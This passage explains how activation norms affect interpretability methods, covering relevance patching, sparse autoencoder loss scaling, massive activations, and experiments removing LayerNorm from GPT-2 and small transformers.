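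Relevance patching, the method in *RelP* (2025), changes the rules of the backward pass to reduce such errors and leaves the forward pass unchanged. The version in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) treats the normalization scale and attention pattern as constants in the backward pass. It also halves the gradient through the product in a gated MLP, since both factors depend on the same input. *RelP* reports more faithful estimates than attribution patching with similar compute. Because the method changes several rules together, the improvement may not come from how it treats normalization.

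### Rescaling for sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild a stream vector x from a small number of active features. A common training loss is

‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (sum of the feature activations)

where x̂ is the rebuilt vector and λ sets the pressure to use few features. If the stream becomes c times as long, the first term grows by c² and the second by c. The pressure towards sparsity therefore becomes c times weaker relative to the error. Between norms of 100 and 488, the same λ would be almost five times weaker at the later layer, and the autoencoder there would tend to use more features.

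A standard remedy is to multiply all activations at a layer by one constant, chosen to give every layer the same average squared norm. This keeps the differences in length between tokens. Squared reconstruction error also depends on scale. An error 10% as long as the stream has a squared size of 100 at norm 100 and about 2,380 at norm 488, although both reconstructions are equally good in relative terms. Researchers therefore often report the fraction of variance that the autoencoder fails to explain.

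Massive activations can distort both steps. If one token in 1,000 has 100 times the usual norm, an autoencoder that reconstructed only that token would account for 91% of the total squared norm. Scaling all tokens by a constant based on the average squared norm would also make the ordinary tokens' norms too small. Excluding attention sinks or handling them separately avoids both problems.

Reconstructions with the same relative error can still affect the model differently. The sparsity term tends to make reconstructions too short. If researchers put a reconstruction back into the stream at 90% of its proper length, normalization removes the difference in length from the next sublayer's input, but an ordinary later write turns the stream by 18.4 degrees instead of 16.7.

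### Models without normalization

Baroni and colleagues studied some of these problems by removing LayerNorm from all four sizes of GPT-2. They replaced the standard deviation in each normalization with a fixed average, one block at a time, and fine-tuned the model after each step. They also added a loss term that penalized differences in the stream's standard deviation across token positions. GPT-2 XL ended with a loss of 2.505 on web text, compared with 2.480 for a model fine-tuned for the same length of time with normalization.

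In the small model without normalization, the error of direct logit attribution necessarily fell from 49% to zero, because the final step is linear and removing one write cannot rescale the others. Attribution patching was tested on 480 prompts with two names by replacing the stream before each block, and its estimates were no more accurate without LayerNorm. Other nonlinear steps, such as attention and the MLPs, apparently limit the method more. This is one task in one small model, but it suggests that much of relevance patching's advantage may come from its rules for steps other than LayerNorm.

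The modified models are imperfect substitutes for the originals. Removing the confidence neurons of GPT-2 medium no longer affected the loss, and the model became overconfident. The first token's norm stayed between about 300 and 500, but it jumps to about 3,600 in the original. The share of heads that attend strongly to the first token fell only from 55% to 45%, so most attention sinks do not require a very long first-token vector. On an unfiltered text collection, a few sequences raised the XL model's average loss to 130, although its median loss was close to the original's.

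Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, removed normalization gradually during training. In small models of 1 to 30 million parameters, removing it everywhere except before the output raised the loss by about 0.7–1.5%. Attribution in these models still needs a fixed final scale. When they removed the final normalization too, the logits grew rapidly, because a model that already gives the right token the highest logit can lower its loss by scaling up all its logits. An extra loss term that held the final stream near a target size largely prevented this.

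Vectors moved between layers need rescaling even more when normalization has been removed. Each layer of the modified GPT-2 models divides by its own fixed number, chosen to match the usual size of the stream there. If a researcher moves a vector of norm 100 to a layer where the stream normally has norm 488, the next sublayer receives it at about a fifth of the usual strength. In an ordinary Pre-LN model, normalization would have corrected this.
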